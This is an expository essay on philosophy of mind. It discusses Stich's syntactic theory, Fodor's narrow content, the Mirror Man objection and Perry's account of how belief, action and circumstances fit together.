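Reports from remote cultures cause a similar difficulty. The anthropologist Evans-Pritchard wrote that the Nuer, a people of East Africa, believe that a cucumber used in certain sacrifices is an ox. A listener first tries to imagine someone saying this in earnest, and most easily imagines a person who has gone mad. The belief seems more sensible once the listener learns about the rituals and other beliefs that go with it. But these also show how far the Nuer's surrounding beliefs differ from the listener's, which makes it doubtful whether "a cucumber is an ox" describes what they believe. Anthropologists often deal with this by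 keeping the local word and explaining at length how people use it.

Stich thinks that such people have states that work like beliefs and may serve them very well, but that no content sentence fits those states. This would be a serious problem for a psychology whose laws are about people who believe that p. Aydede (1998), in *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism*, sums up the charge as parochialism, meaning that such a psychology would miss many generalisations about children, people from exotic cultures, people with perceptual or cognitive impairments, and higher animals. It might fail to apply to them even where their thinking followed the same pattern as the psychologist's.

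Stich's own forgery example suggests a partial answer. If context can make a comparison precise, psychologists could agree on a fixed context and standard, and even on whose beliefs to use for comparison. This would reduce the vagueness, and different psychologists would no longer give different verdicts. But the Nuer and Fido would be no closer to the standard, so the complaint about missed generalisations would remain.

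### The syntactic theory of mind

Stich's alternative, the syntactic theory of mind, keeps the internal states but does not classify them by content. The theorist assigns each state to a formula, chosen so that the causal relations between states mirror formal relations between formulas. A formula's form is its structure, such as whether it is a conditional, and the theory does not use what the formula means. A state that works like a belief is a B-state, and one that works like a desire is a D-state. Here is one generalisation in both vocabularies:

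- **Content:** anyone who believes that p, and believes that if p then q, will typically come to believe that q.
- **Syntax:** anyone who has a B-state mapped to the formula P, and a B-state mapped to P → Q, will typically come to have a B-state mapped to Q.

Suppose that Mrs. T accepts "If McKinley was assassinated, he was buried in Ohio", and then says that he was buried in Ohio. If she no longer believes that McKinley was assassinated, the generalisation about content does not apply to her, but the syntactic one does, because her state still combines with others as it always did. Other generalisations connect stimuli to B-states, and B-states and D-states to movements. The neural states that map to P can differ between people.

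The syntactic theory leaves open what the states are about. Fodor imagined one program that simulates the Six Day War and another that simulates a game of chess. By an unlikely accident, both compile to the same machine code, so the computer goes through the same steps for each. Nothing in those steps determines whether a symbol stands for a tank division or a knight. Stich concluded that assigning content to people's states requires facts about their history, their community and the objects around them. The syntactic theory does not need those facts because its laws do not mention content. Stich argued that the cognitive psychologists of the 1970s and early 1980s were already producing theories of this kind, although many observers thought the psychologists' generalisations were about content.

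### Would syntax do any better?

Aydede argues that if content has the defects Stich describes, syntactic types have them too. His argument turns on how a brain state comes to count as a token of one formula and not another. Stich agrees that this is not a matter of the state's shape in the brain. It depends on the state's causal relations, so the theory has to define all its types together. Aydede writes the whole theory as one long statement:

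T[s₁, s₂, …, B(P₁), B(P₂), …, D(P₁), D(P₂), …, b₁, b₂, …]

Here the s's are types of stimulus and the b's are types of movement. B(P₁) is the set of physical states that count as B-states mapped to the formula P₁, and D(P₁) is the corresponding set of D-states. B and D are whichever pair of functions makes the statement true. A state belongs to B(P₁) only if it has the causal role that the theory as a whole gives to P₁. Aydede points out that some philosophers have tried to define content in the same way, using propositions where Stich uses formulas. He thinks both projects face the same problem of saying when states in two people are of the same type.

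Stich's own example of Helen Keller shows how serious this problem is. He requires states of the same type to have "pretty much the same" causal links with stimuli and behaviour as well as with each other. Keller, who was blind and deaf, could come to believe that there was a fat cat in the room if someone she trusted told her so. But no sight or sound would give her that belief, so Stich concludes that her state and his differ in syntactic type. The syntactic theory would then need separate generalisations for the two of them, although the everyday category of belief covers both. If Stich relaxed the requirement to include her, he would have to judge how much similarity is enough, and he had objected to content because it depends on such judgements.

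Even so, the syntactic theory keeps some of its advantage. It ignores reference, and a state's type depends on what the state would do in combination with other states, not on which other beliefs the person has. Mrs. T's state therefore keeps its type as her memories disappear. Aydede's objection is strongest for people whose perception or reasoning works differently.

Aydede also argues that theorists could not start building a syntactic theory without first describing people's states by their content. He concedes that this concerns how theorists discover the theory, so it does not show that the finished theory would mention content. Like Fodor and Michael Devitt, he also complains that Stich confuses beliefs with reports of beliefs, since the beliefs may not be vague even if the reports are. Stich could answer that laws have to use some predicate, and that laws using the everyday "believes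 that p" will be as vague as that predicate.

Egan (1989) rejected Stich's claim that syntactic theories capture psychological generalisations that theories using content must miss. In her view, syntactic theories also seem unable to explain many regularities in behaviour that content explains easily. A possible example is that people who believe their building is on fire usually leave it. Some take the stairs and others climb out of a window, so their movements have little in common. They all perform the same action, leaving the building, but a theory whose generalisations predict only movements has no category for that action.

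In a later essay, Egan accepted Stich's account of everyday content and agreed that the core laws of a computational theory should not mention content. But she argued, drawing on the science of vision, that content is still needed to explain how a computation amounts to a capacity such as seeing. Stich replied that this may be a different kind of content, a possibility he took from the philosopher Robert Cummins. On Egan's account, the content of a visual state depends on which features of the surroundings it tracks. Mrs. T's memory loss would make little or no difference to what her visual states tracked, so a vision scientist would assign them the same content before and after her illness. If everyday content depends on a person's other beliefs, as Egan accepts, the two kinds of content are different.

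But the reply does not cover the flourishing branches of psychology that, as Stich now concedes, appear to use the everyday notion of belief. He finds their success puzzling because everyday practice can attribute the same content to states in the heads of Einstein, a brain-damaged person and a dog, and he would have expected such a mixed category to hinder science. If these branches do use the everyday notion, then a category can be vague and depend on the speaker and still have a place in science, contrary to what the 1983 argument required.

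### How closely folk psychology has to fit

In *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, Horgan and Woodward (1985) defend everyday explanations in another way. They say that Stich and Paul Churchland, who also argued that folk psychology is false, rely on an "implausibly stringent" idea of how it would have to fit with other theories. They divide folk psychology into principles and an existential thesis. One of the principles is, roughly, that people who want something and believe a certain action is the best way to get it will perform that action unless something interferes. The existential thesis is that people really have the beliefs and desires that others commonly attribute to them. Horgan and Woodward think the principles are largely correct and everyday attributions are often true.

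Churchland argued that folk psychology is probably false because it probably cannot be reduced to neuroscience. Horgan and Woodward reply that this does not follow. As Davidson suggested, each individual belief may be a brain event with all the effects people attribute to it, even if no law connects that type of belief with a type of brain event.

The same reply works against any attempt to show that beliefs do not exist because cognitive science classifies internal states differently. It gives less support to the claim that belief is a scientific category, since on Davidson's view the laws are not about beliefs. To support that claim, Horgan and Woodward rely on existing psychological theories that use concepts recognisably like belief and desire. Two of their examples are attribution theory, which is about how people explain behaviour, and cognitive dissonance theory, which is about conflicts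 between attitudes. Stich later said that attribution theory had hardly been flourishing, though he thought there were plenty of better examples.

Horgan and Woodward also compare someone who uses folk psychology to a detective or a historian, who applies familiar causal generalisations to particular events rather than trying to discover new ones. People have judged for centuries that camels die from lack of water, and the judgement is no worse for having changed so little. Horgan and Woodward accept that science could still refute folk psychology, for example if radical behaviourism turned out to be correct.

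### No scientific category, or no beliefs?

In *What is folk psychology?*, Stich and Ravenscroft (1994) distinguish eliminativism, the view that beliefs do not exist, from the claim that a mature science of the mind will not refer to beliefs. If beliefs do not exist, a mature science should not refer to them. The reverse inference, that beliefs do not exist if a mature science does not refer to them, is much less secure, and they say that explicit arguments for it are hard to find.

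Birthday presents exist although no science recognises them. Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991) suggest in *Staving Off Catastrophe* that beliefs might differ from such things because people use beliefs in causal explanations. If no respectable science recognises beliefs, those explanations may be false. We could still say that people have beliefs, just as we can call someone phlegmatic without thinking that the person has too much phlegm. Jones and colleagues would not think beliefs in this sense worth arguing over. That may be a reason to care less about whether beliefs exist, but it does not show that they don't exist.

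Stich's position changed several times. In 1983 he left open whether the terms of folk psychology refer to anything. In 1990, with William Ramsey and Joseph Garon, he argued that common-sense belief is incompatible with certain connectionist models, which represent memory as a network of simple connected units. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, an essay by Egan, explains that their argument assumes folk psychology treats beliefs as functionally discrete states, each able to play its own causal role. In some networks, the same connections store everything, so no part corresponds to a single belief. Even if the reasoning is sound, it counts against beliefs only if human memory works like those networks.

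Stich gave up eliminativism in *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996). He had come to think that the step from "folk psychology is false" to "there are no beliefs" depends on a theory of how words refer. People once had wildly false theories about the stars, but the stars exist. Chemists had a false theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, and phlogiston does not exist. An eliminativist has to show that belief is like phlogiston rather than the stars, and Stich no longer thought a theory of reference could settle this.

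Stich also became more cautious about the scientific question, writing that "the jury is still out" on whether a successful science can use categories such as belief. In his reply to Egan, he admitted that he had never clearly explained why the arguments of his 1983 book had stopped convincing him.

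## Narrow content: belief with the circumstances removed

Fodor agreed with Stich that replicas must share the states that explain their behaviour, but he did not conclude that psychology should do without content. During the 1980s he defended a kind of content that replicas share. The first version appeared in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980), which Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*.

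### Methodological solipsism

Methodological solipsism, a phrase Fodor took from Putnam, is the research policy that psychologists should study mental processes without regard to what exists outside the thinker. It doesn't require accepting solipsism, the doctrine that nothing exists outside one's own mind. Fodor derived the policy from the idea that the mind is a kind of computer. A computer manipulates symbols according to their form, regardless of what they refer to or whether they are true. If thinking is computation, the same holds for thinking. Fodor called this the formality condition.

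Fodor's example was a program that Terry Winograd described in 1971. It answered questions and followed instructions, more or less in English, about some blocks that it seemed to perceive and move. The blocks did not exist, but Winograd had arranged the computer's memory as it would have been if they had. Fodor called the machine "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot" and commented that all its beliefs were false, but that this did not affect how it worked.

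Fodor accepted that this policy rules out a psychology of knowledge, because knowing something requires it to be true. Stich had reached the same result from the principle of autonomy. They disagreed about belief. Suppose John wants to meet the girl who lives next door. If he thinks of her as the girl next door, he will probably call on his neighbours. If he thinks she lives in Latvia, he will not, although she is still the person he wants to meet. What he does depends on how he represents her, and Fodor supposed that different ways of representing her are formally different symbols in John's head. A psychology that sorted states by form would then also sort them by content, "plus or minus a bit".

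Sam and Misha each think "I'm ill". The same symbols, including the indexical "I", run through both their heads, but Sam may be right and Misha wrong. Fodor thought that psychology needs a classification on which they have the same belief, to explain why they behave alike. He recommended also using a second classification, on which their beliefs differ, because it is needed to keep track of truth.

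Fodor did not expect the second classification to yield a science. Laws connecting thinkers with the things they think about would have to describe those things in scientific terms, such as "NaCl" for salt. People can think about anything, so psychologists would have to wait until every other science was finished. This conclusion depends on his assumption that the laws could not use everyday descriptions such as "salt".

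### A function from contexts to wide contents

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor defined the content that replicas share by taking wide content and removing what the circumstances contribute. The result, narrow content, is a function that assigns one wide content to each context, meaning the circumstances a thinker is in. Two thoughts have the same narrow content only if they would have the same wide content whenever they were in the same context.

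Suppose Oscar and his double from Twin Earth meet on a spaceship, look at the same beaker, and each think "that beaker contains water".

| Where the thinker acquired "water" thoughts | Wide content of the thought | If the beaker holds H2O | If the beaker holds XYZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | That beaker contains H2O | True | False |
| Twin Earth | That beaker contains XYZ | False | True |

The narrow content is the function *n* that maps the first column to the second, so *n*(Earth) is the content that the beaker contains H2O, and *n*(Twin Earth) is the content that it contains XYZ. Oscar and his double share *n*, but they are in different rows. The context has to include the thinker's history because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, taking Oscar to Twin Earth would not immediately change what his thoughts are about. So the two men can stand side by side and still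 have thoughts that differ in wide content.

The word "I" works similarly. Its one rule is that it refers to whoever is speaking or thinking. Given Sam as input, "I'm ill" yields the content that Sam is ill, and given Misha, that Misha is ill. But any competent speaker knows the rule for "I", whereas nobody in 1750 could have filled in the second column of the table. Fodor's definition also gives no method for finding out which function a particular thought has. Someone has to work out the wide contents first and derive the narrow content from them.

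### Two purposes for reporting beliefs

In the chapter *Content for psychology*, Carruthers and George Botterill argue that psychology needs narrow content even if everyday talk often uses wide content. Suppose one man sees a vicious cat, thinks "that cat is dangerous" and kicks out at it. Another man hallucinates such a cat and kicks in exactly the same way. Gareth Evans and John McDowell held that a thought about a particular object cannot exist without the object. On their view, the second man only seems to himself to think "that cat is dangerous", because there is no cat.

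But he kicked for a reason. Evans and McDowell could say that he acted on a general belief, such as that a dangerous cat was nearby. Carruthers replies that the man's only conscious thought was "that cat is dangerous", so on their account his kick would have had only unconscious causes. The same would presumably be true of the man who faced a real cat. It is simpler to say that both men had the same type of thought and acted on it.

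Carruthers also appeals to psychological laws, such as the law that people try to avoid or deflect whatever they take to be a threat. The law covers many people and many threats, so "that is a threat to me" has to count as the same thought whoever thinks it and whatever it is about. A defender of wide content could instead generalise over people and objects, saying that anyone who believes of some object that it threatens him or her will try to avoid it. This version covers real cats but not hallucinated ones, so hallucination is the harder case for wide content.

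Carruthers illustrates everyday talk about belief with two men, Peter and Paul, hammering on the door of a lottery booth. An onlooker asked why they are doing this may say that they both believe the same thing, that they have won. If Paul turns out to have misread his ticket, it becomes natural to say that their beliefs differ, since only Peter's is true. Whether we describe their beliefs as the same can therefore depend on whether we are explaining their behaviour or asking who was right.

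People often want to know what others believe so that they can learn about the world, and wide content is enough for this purpose. For example, a museum guard who has not seen a new sculpture hears a visitor say that it was not worth the price. The guard understands the remark without knowing whether the visitor is looking at the sculpture or is blind and feeling it. He only needs to know which object the visitor means and what the visitor thinks of it.

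Carruthers suggests that "A believes that P" may mean that A's belief is similar enough, for the purpose at hand, to the one the speaker would express by saying "P". This is close to Stich's 1983 account of belief reports. Stich thought this dependence on purpose made such reports unfit for science, while Carruthers thinks a psychologist can fix the purpose as explanation and so obtain narrow content. Fixing the purpose removes one source of variation but does not settle how similar two beliefs must be, which was the difficulty with Mrs. T.

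### Can each belief be given an inner core?

Perry's distinction between the state a believer is in and what he or she believes has a similar structure. In both accounts, something that replicas share combines with their circumstances to determine what they believe. But on Perry's distinction, Sam and Misha can be in the same state and believe different things without that state having a content of its own. Fodor goes further and classifies the state by what it would represent in each context.

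Brown (1987), in *What is a belief state?*, discussed the hope that beliefs can be divided into a core, which depends only on the believer's intrinsic properties, and a periphery, which depends on the believer's history, surroundings and linguistic community. Jaegwon Kim, for example, had suggested that the core could explain whatever the whole belief explains.

The core and what is believed can vary independently. In Burge's example, the patient and his counterpart are in the same inner state but believe different things about their ailments. The reverse happens in a puzzle by Saul Kripke. Pierre grows up in France and forms a belief he expresses as "Londres est jolie". He later moves to London, picks up English from the people around him, and decides that "London is not pretty". He never realises that Londres and London are the same city. His beliefs contradict each other in wide content,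 but he could not discover this by reasoning alone. A natural response is that his two ways of thinking about London differ in narrow content.

Brown (1992), in *Direct and Indirect Belief*, proposed to characterise a person's inner state by what the person believes directly. People believe other things indirectly, by virtue of their direct beliefs. According to Brown's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can find the narrow contents by starting with everything a person believes and removing whatever some possible duplicate would not believe. He compares belief with seeing an apple. A person sees an apple by seeing its facing surface, which she would still see if someone had cut away the rest. Similarly, Oscar believes that water is wet by believing that the colourless, odourless liquid called "water" is wet, which his double also believes.

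The concept of a liquid has to be subtracted too. On another planet, people might use the word "liquid" for very fine grains of solid, and a duplicate of Oscar living there would not have beliefs about liquids. Brown suggests treating narrowness as a matter of degree, so that one content can be narrower than another even if none is completely narrow.

The method has a more serious limitation. It might identify the narrow content of all a person's beliefs taken together, but Brown says it is unclear how to apply it to a single belief. His 1982 dissertation, *Beliefs and Their Objects*, had likewise tied the complete description of a belief state to everything a person immediately believes. Stich had asked for more in 1978, namely an inner belief corresponding to each ordinary one.

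### Narrow content without truth or a "that"-clause

Stich had also argued that whatever replicas share has no truth value and so is not a belief. Fodor agreed that narrow contents cannot be true or false on their own, but added that they can be evaluated relative to a context. In Carruthers's terms, the type of thought that Oscar and his double share has no truth value, but each man's token of that type does.

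Narrow content is also hard to put into words. The thought that Oscar and his double share is neither that water is wet, which the double does not think, nor that XYZ is wet, which Oscar does not think. Fodor said that one could only "sneak up on" the shared content by mentioning the English sentence "water is wet". Carruthers thinks this is a trivial fact about English. The speaker's word "water" refers to H2O, so using it in a "that"-clause brings in the wide content. It is also doubtful that every thought must fit a "that"-clause, since a cat may think about birds without having any concept that an English word expresses.

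Stich helped Fodor by inventing a notation. "Believes that [p]", with square brackets, is true of everyone who believes that p and of all their replicas. So Oscar and his double both believe that [water is wet]. The brackets let psychologists state laws about narrow content, but they group together too many people. A chemist who believes that water is wet also believes that [water is wet], although Oscar and the chemist think of water very differently. Brown objects that narrow content was supposed to capture such differences.

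Narrow content can also have truth conditions of its own. For each context, we can ask whether the thought would be true if someone had it in that context. "That beaker contains water" is true if the beaker holds the same stuff that the thinker's "water" thoughts come from, whether this is H2O or XYZ. It is false if those thoughts come from H2O and the beaker holds sulphuric acid. Oscar and his double share this condition, which Robert Stalnaker, in his work on language, calls a diagonal proposition.

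Ned Block and Stalnaker argued that every obvious way to specify which contexts count fails. If the contexts are all those in which someone has an inner sentence of the same form, they include some in which that sentence means that dogs have fur. If the sentence must keep its wide content, the contexts exclude Oscar's double. If it must keep its narrow content, the definition of narrow content is circular.

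David Chalmers avoids this problem by asking what a thinker should conclude on learning that a scenario is actual. If Oscar learned that the lakes around him had always been full of XYZ, he should conclude that water is XYZ, not that the lakes contain no water. But the scenario has to be described without words like "water", whose meaning depends on circumstances, and critics doubt that there are enough other words to describe it.

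### Does narrow content classify what syntax does not?

In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, first published in 1991, Stich set aside the worry about expressing narrow content and argued that it would be of little use to psychology. He compared it with two ways of sorting states by syntax. A state's "skinny" syntax depends only on how it interacts with other inner states. Its "fat" syntax, which Stich preferred, also depends on how it interacts with stimuli and behaviour. Replicas share both fat syntax and narrow content, so the two classifications might seem to coincide.

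Beliefs with the same narrow content can differ in syntax. Helen Keller's belief that there is a fat cat in the room has the same narrow content as Stich's, but differs from it in fat syntax. People who reason well and people who reason badly may share many beliefs, although their inner states interact so differently that even their skinny syntax differs. Stich inferred that if the mind is a computer whose operations depend only on syntax, narrow content is too coarse to state many of the generalisations that describe it. He added that narrow content is as vague and as dependent on conversational context as the wide content from which Fodor constructed it.

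Kenneth Taylor replied that Stich had relied on his own bracket notation, and that under Fodor's definition Keller's thought and Stich's might differ in wide content in some contexts, in which case they would also differ in narrow content. Stich answered that he did not know what it would mean to put himself in Keller's context, or whether he would have to be blind and deaf there. He also suspected that if narrow content distinguished him from Keller, it would distinguish nearly everyone from everyone else, so that only replicas would have the same thoughts.

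Narrow content therefore groups Keller with Stich, which syntax does not. Whether this is a defect depends on what psychological laws are for. Fodor distinguished laws from the mechanisms that implement them. It is more or less a law that tall parents have tall children, but the mechanism involves genes, and an account of it does not mention height. Similarly, a law about people who believe there is a cat in the room could hold for both Keller and Stich, although different computations implement it in each. This answers the complaint that narrow content is too coarse, but not the complaint that it is vague.

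### Mirror Man

Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne made the most sustained attack on the idea in their book *Narrow Content* (2018). Their summary, *Précis of narrow content* (2020), defines a content assignment as a rule that gives every possible thought a content. The assignment is narrow if it never gives different contents to two thoughts that are alike in themselves and in their relations to the rest of the thinker's inner life. Some narrow assignments obviously exist, such as the one that gives every thought the same content, so the interesting question is whether any of them is useful.

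A plausible minimum is that the content, together with some facts about where the thought occurs, should determine whether the thought is true. The argument concerns which facts these are:

- **The world alone is not enough.** Varnsen and his replica sit in identical offices, each thinking "I am in room 250", but the replica is in room 251. The thinker has to be added.
- **The world and the thinker are not enough.** Loop Lady's inner life repeats itself exactly, and a thought that is true in one cycle may be false in another. The time has to be added.
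- **The world, the thinker and the time are not enough.** Mirror Man's brain is perfectly symmetrical, and he has two matching thoughts at once, each of which he would express as "Kit is human". The one on the left is about a person and is true. The one on the right is about a wax figure and is false.

Adding the thought itself to the list solves the problem too easily, because every thought could then have the same content, and the differences in truth value would come from which thought it was. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne conclude that defenders of narrow content must say what else it is supposed to explain. They doubt, for example, that it can explain rational connections between thoughts. Mirror Man's left-hand thought follows from itself but not from his right-hand thought, although both have the same narrow content.

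Jerzak (2020), in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content*, calls the case a "formidable stumbling-block" for anyone who thinks that inner states fix content. Chalmers and Jerzak suggested that mirror images are not really alike, and Anandi Hattiangadi suggested that the two halves of the brain are two thinkers. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's book contains other cases designed to withstand these replies. Sawyer (2020), in *The nature of content*, objects that many of the book's arguments fail because they do not separate indexical thoughts from others. This objection fits Varnsen's "I" better than Mirror Man's "Kit", which is a name.

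Another response assigns narrow content to the whole thinker rather than to single thoughts. Mirror Man then has only one content, as he would on Brown's method. Byrne (2020), in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*, thinks a framework of this kind is better, but that it strengthens the case against narrow content. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne conceded in reply that some of their objections to the framework were not decisive, and that Mirror Man would be no threat on one version of it.

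Chalmers also proposed relaxing the definition so that content may depend on which thinker or which thought is involved, as long as it depends on nothing outside the thinker. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne suspect that the relaxed definition imposes no interesting restriction. It also wouldn't help Fodor, who wanted a content that replicas share, because it would allow their contents to differ. *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?* (Bourget and Mendelovici 2021) questions whether Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's book targets what defenders of narrow content have in mind.

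Fodor's function can accommodate Mirror Man if his two thoughts have different contexts, one involving a person and the other a wax figure. This comes close to adding the thought itself to the list, so Fodor would have to say what the shared content explains. He would say it explains behaviour, which the book discusses only briefly. The argument therefore damages the view that narrow content captures truth and rationality more than it damages Fodor's original reason for wanting narrow content.

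### Fodor's change of mind

Fodor had given up narrow content long before this debate. In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), he argued that psychological laws could use wide content after all, with inner sentences as the mechanism that implements them. Thoughts with the same wide content can involve different inner sentences, and the same inner sentence can have different wide contents in different circumstances. He now thought that neither possibility prevented such a science.

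In Twin Earth cases, people with the same inner sentences have thoughts with different wide contents. Fodor replied that there is no XYZ, and that psychological laws need to hold only in situations that the laws of nature allow. In other cases, a person has different inner sentences about the same thing. Oedipus was content to marry Jocasta but horrified to have married his mother, who was the same woman. Fodor accepted that such cases occur but argued that they must be exceptions, because people usually get what they want when they act on their beliefs, and they could not if they were often ignorant of such facts. Psychological laws hold only other things being equal, so some exceptions do not refute them.

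Carruthers objects that this gives the wrong explanation of why Oedipus blinded himself. Oedipus did it because he realised that Jocasta was his mother, not just because he acquired new inner sentences that referred to her. Fodor has a partial answer. "My mother" represents a family relationship and "Jocasta" does not, so the new sentences also differ in what they represent. This answer does not work for Pierre, whose two names for London represent only the city.

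Fodor's reply to Twin Earth also does not extend to indexicals. Sam and Misha can both think "I'm ill" without any impossible chemistry, and cases like theirs happen every day. Their beliefs have different wide contents, yet both men are likely to go to bed. We can state a law that covers them both in terms of wide content only if we include how each belief is related to the person who has it, as in "people who believe themselves to be ill tend to go to bed."

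## Perry's reply: folk psychology compensates for circumstances

When Sam and Misha each think "I'm ill", Sam believes that Sam is ill and Misha believes that Misha is ill. Their actions differ in the same way, since Sam puts Sam to bed and Misha puts Misha to bed. Perry and several colleagues developed accounts of belief and action on which such a match is normal. If they are right, the dependence of belief on circumstances need not undermine explanations of behaviour, because what people achieve by moving also depends on circumstances.

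Perry's essay "Circumstantial Attitudes and Benevolent Cognition" appeared in *Language, mind and logic* in 1986, and he later reprinted it in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical and Other Essays, Expanded Edition*. In *The Prince and the Phone Booth*, Crimmins and Perry (1989) hold that a belief guides reasoning and action in a way that tends to get the agent what she wants, provided that the belief is true. This principle suggests that "benevolent" cognition benefits the person who has it, though not necessarily anyone else.

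The argument below is a reconstruction. It combines this principle with two papers on action that Perry wrote with David Israel and Syun Tutiya.

### From movement to action

In *Actions and Movements*, Israel, Perry and Tutiya (1991) asked how people's actions are related to the movements of their bodies. They answered that an agent performs an action in virtue of the movements she makes and the wider circumstances in which she makes them. They meant this to be part of a theory covering autonomous robots as well as people. The paper leaves out how either kind of agent processes information, so it supplies only the half of the argument that concerns results.

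*Executions, Motivations, and Accomplishments*, a later paper by Israel, Perry and Tutiya (1993), opens with an example that brings in the agent's attitudes. Brutus wanted to kill Caesar. He believed that Caesar was an ordinary mortal, so that plunging a knife into his heart was a way of killing him. He had not forgotten the knife he was carrying, and in the Forum he could see Caesar beside him, on his left. He therefore stabbed the man to his left, and thereby killed Caesar.

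Brutus's body contributed only an arm movement. Because he was holding a knife and Caesar was on his left, moving his arm was a way of stabbing Caesar. Because Caesar was mortal, stabbing him was a way of killing him. The same movement would have killed Cicero if he had been standing there instead, and nobody if the knife had been a stage prop.

Imagine a replica of Brutus in a distant Forum, standing next to a different man called "Caesar". The replica moves his arm just as Brutus does, but he wants to kill this other man, and does. The difference in their desires looks like a problem only if we are trying to explain the movement, which they share. Someone who asks why Brutus killed Caesar is asking about something they do not share, and it would be strange if the answer identified the same victim in both cases.

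### Beliefs as things in the head

The other half of the argument depends on an account of how circumstances help determine what a belief is about. Crimmins and Perry start from individual beliefs, which Stich called tokens, and treat them as particular things in the head that begin and end, like headaches. The content of a belief depends on its internal structure and on its connections with the person's surroundings and the rest of her mind.

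In their account, beliefs are made up of ideas, which stand for properties, and notions, which stand for individuals. Their main example comes from Mark Twain's *The Prince and the Pauper*, in which Prince Edward changes places with a poor boy. Miles Hendon, a penniless nobleman, meets the prince, who is dressed in rags, and forms a notion of him. The notion is of Edward because Edward was the boy in front of Miles when Miles formed it to keep track of information about that boy. If Miles had met a different boy, the same notion would have been about that boy.

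Miles already had another notion of Edward, formed when he heard of the prince's birth. He believes that Edward Tudor is of royal blood, but he does not bow to the boy in rags. The proposition that Edward is of royal blood cannot by itself explain this, because Miles believes it. He does not bow because his belief contains the old notion, while what he now sees is connected with a new one, and he has not linked the two.

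So Perry does not think that content alone explains what people do. How a person moves depends on which notions and ideas are active in his head and how they are connected. Stich and Fodor could accept this. But Crimmins and Perry add that notions and ideas have content because of their connections with the world. Stich denied that whatever replicas share has content in this way.

### Two cups

A simple case shows how the two halves combine. Ann is sitting at her kitchen table with a cup of tea in front of her. Far away, a replica of Ann is sitting at a similar table with another cup of tea. Each wants a drink and reaches out.

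| | Ann | Ann's replica |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Ann can get cup 1 by reaching out | The replica can get cup 2 by reaching out |
| Desire | That Ann has cup 1 | That the replica has cup 2 |
| Movement | The right arm extends and the hand closes | The right arm extends and the hand closes |
| Result | Ann has cup 1 | The replica has cup 2 |

The women's beliefs, desires and results all differ, but the same explanation fits both, namely that she wanted the cup in front of her and believed she could get it by reaching out. This explanation also supports the generalisation that, other things being equal, anyone who wants a cup and believes she can get it by reaching out will reach out and get it, if she is right. The generalisation covers any number of people and cups because it specifies no particular cup, only that the person gets the one she wants.

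This match is not a coincidence, because what Ann believes and what she achieves both depend on which cup is in front of her. Her belief is about cup 1 because light from that cup reaches her eyes, and cup 1 is also standing where her hand will close. If someone had put a different cup there before she looked, her belief would have been about that cup, and her hand would have closed on it.

Descriptions in terms of content also group together cases in which the movements differ. If Ann's cup had been further to the left, she would have been in a slightly different internal state and moved her arm differently, but she would still have picked up the cup she wanted. Brutus would still have tried to kill Caesar if Caesar had been standing on his right. Someone who knows what Ann and Brutus want can often predict the outcome without knowing the details of the movement or the brain state that caused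 it.

### The condition stated exactly

We can state the idea as a condition. The notation and the wording are a reconstruction, and do not come from Perry's papers. Suppose that a person is in internal state *s* and in circumstances *c*. Then:

- *B(s, c)* is the content of the person's relevant beliefs.
- *D(s, c)* is the content of the desire on which the person acts.
- *m(s)* is the movement that the state causes.
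- *R(m(s), c)* is the result of making that movement in those circumstances.

Compensation holds for *s* over a range of circumstances if the following is true of every *c* in the range:

If *B(s, c)* is true, then *R(m(s), c)* satisfies *D(s, c)*.

In Ann's circumstances, the condition is that if Ann can get cup 1 by reaching out, her movement gives her cup 1, which is what she wants. The same holds for her replica and cup 2 in the replica's circumstances. Ann's desire would not be satisfied if the replica got cup 2, so the content and the result must come from the same circumstances. Stich compares the contents of replicas' beliefs across different circumstances while holding the behaviour fixed. Under the condition, the behaviour also varies, because it is described by its results.

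The movement depends on *s* alone, so the condition is compatible with the reasoning behind the principle of autonomy. Circumstances matter when we say what a person's states are about and what their movements achieve.

Whether true beliefs guarantee success depends on how much we include in *B(s, c)*. If Ann's relevant belief is only that there is a cup in front of her, it can be true and she can still fail to get the cup, because someone has glued it to the table. If she believes that she will get the cup by making the very movement she is about to make, the truth of that belief guarantees success, but the condition then risks being trivial. Crimmins and Perry's principle avoids both problems because it is only that true beliefs are conducive to getting what one wants. A person with a true belief about where the cup is will get it more often than a person with a false one, even though both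 can fail if the cup is glued down.

Even with the fuller belief, some possible creatures would fail the condition. A badly wired woman might want a cup and correctly believe that she can get it by reaching out with her right arm, but stamp her foot because of that belief and desire. Her belief is true, yet she does not get the cup, so compensation fails. Compensation requires a person's states to cause the movements that suit their contents.

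We could make the condition hold for almost any device by choosing some result of its movements, saying that it wants this result, and saying that it believes whatever would have to be true for the result to come about. The condition would then hold by definition and explain nothing. The claim about Ann is worth making because we have independent grounds for saying that she believes something about cup 1, such as her seeing it. Crimmins and Perry's account of how notions get their contents provides grounds of this sort, because it appeals to how Miles formed his notion and not to what he later achieves.

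The condition also requires nothing when the relevant belief is false. If a man hallucinates a cup, reaches for it and gets nothing, that is consistent with compensation. Yet folk psychology explains his reaching as readily as it explains Ann's. To cover his case, Perry would have to rely on the inner half of the account, on which the man's state causes the same movement as Ann's. Compensation explains why people succeed when they are right, but it adds little to explaining attempts based on false beliefs.

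### How far the match extends

Crimmins and Perry distinguish two ways in which circumstances can determine the content of an idea, and compensation is more robust in one than in the other. Some ideas are context-sensitive, meaning that their content changes with the person's circumstances. Ann's idea of the person she is addressing stands for whoever she is addressing at the time. If she believes that this person is hard of hearing, she speaks up. When she turns to someone else, her idea stands for the new listener, who is also the one who hears her words.

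Thoughts about oneself are the safest case, because whoever thinks "I'm ill" is both the person the thought is about and the person who then goes to bed. No change of place or time can make these two different people. Likewise, when Perry's shopper comes to think "I am making a mess", he is the one holding the cart with the torn sack. The content of the idea of being past changes from moment to moment, along with what a person can still affect.

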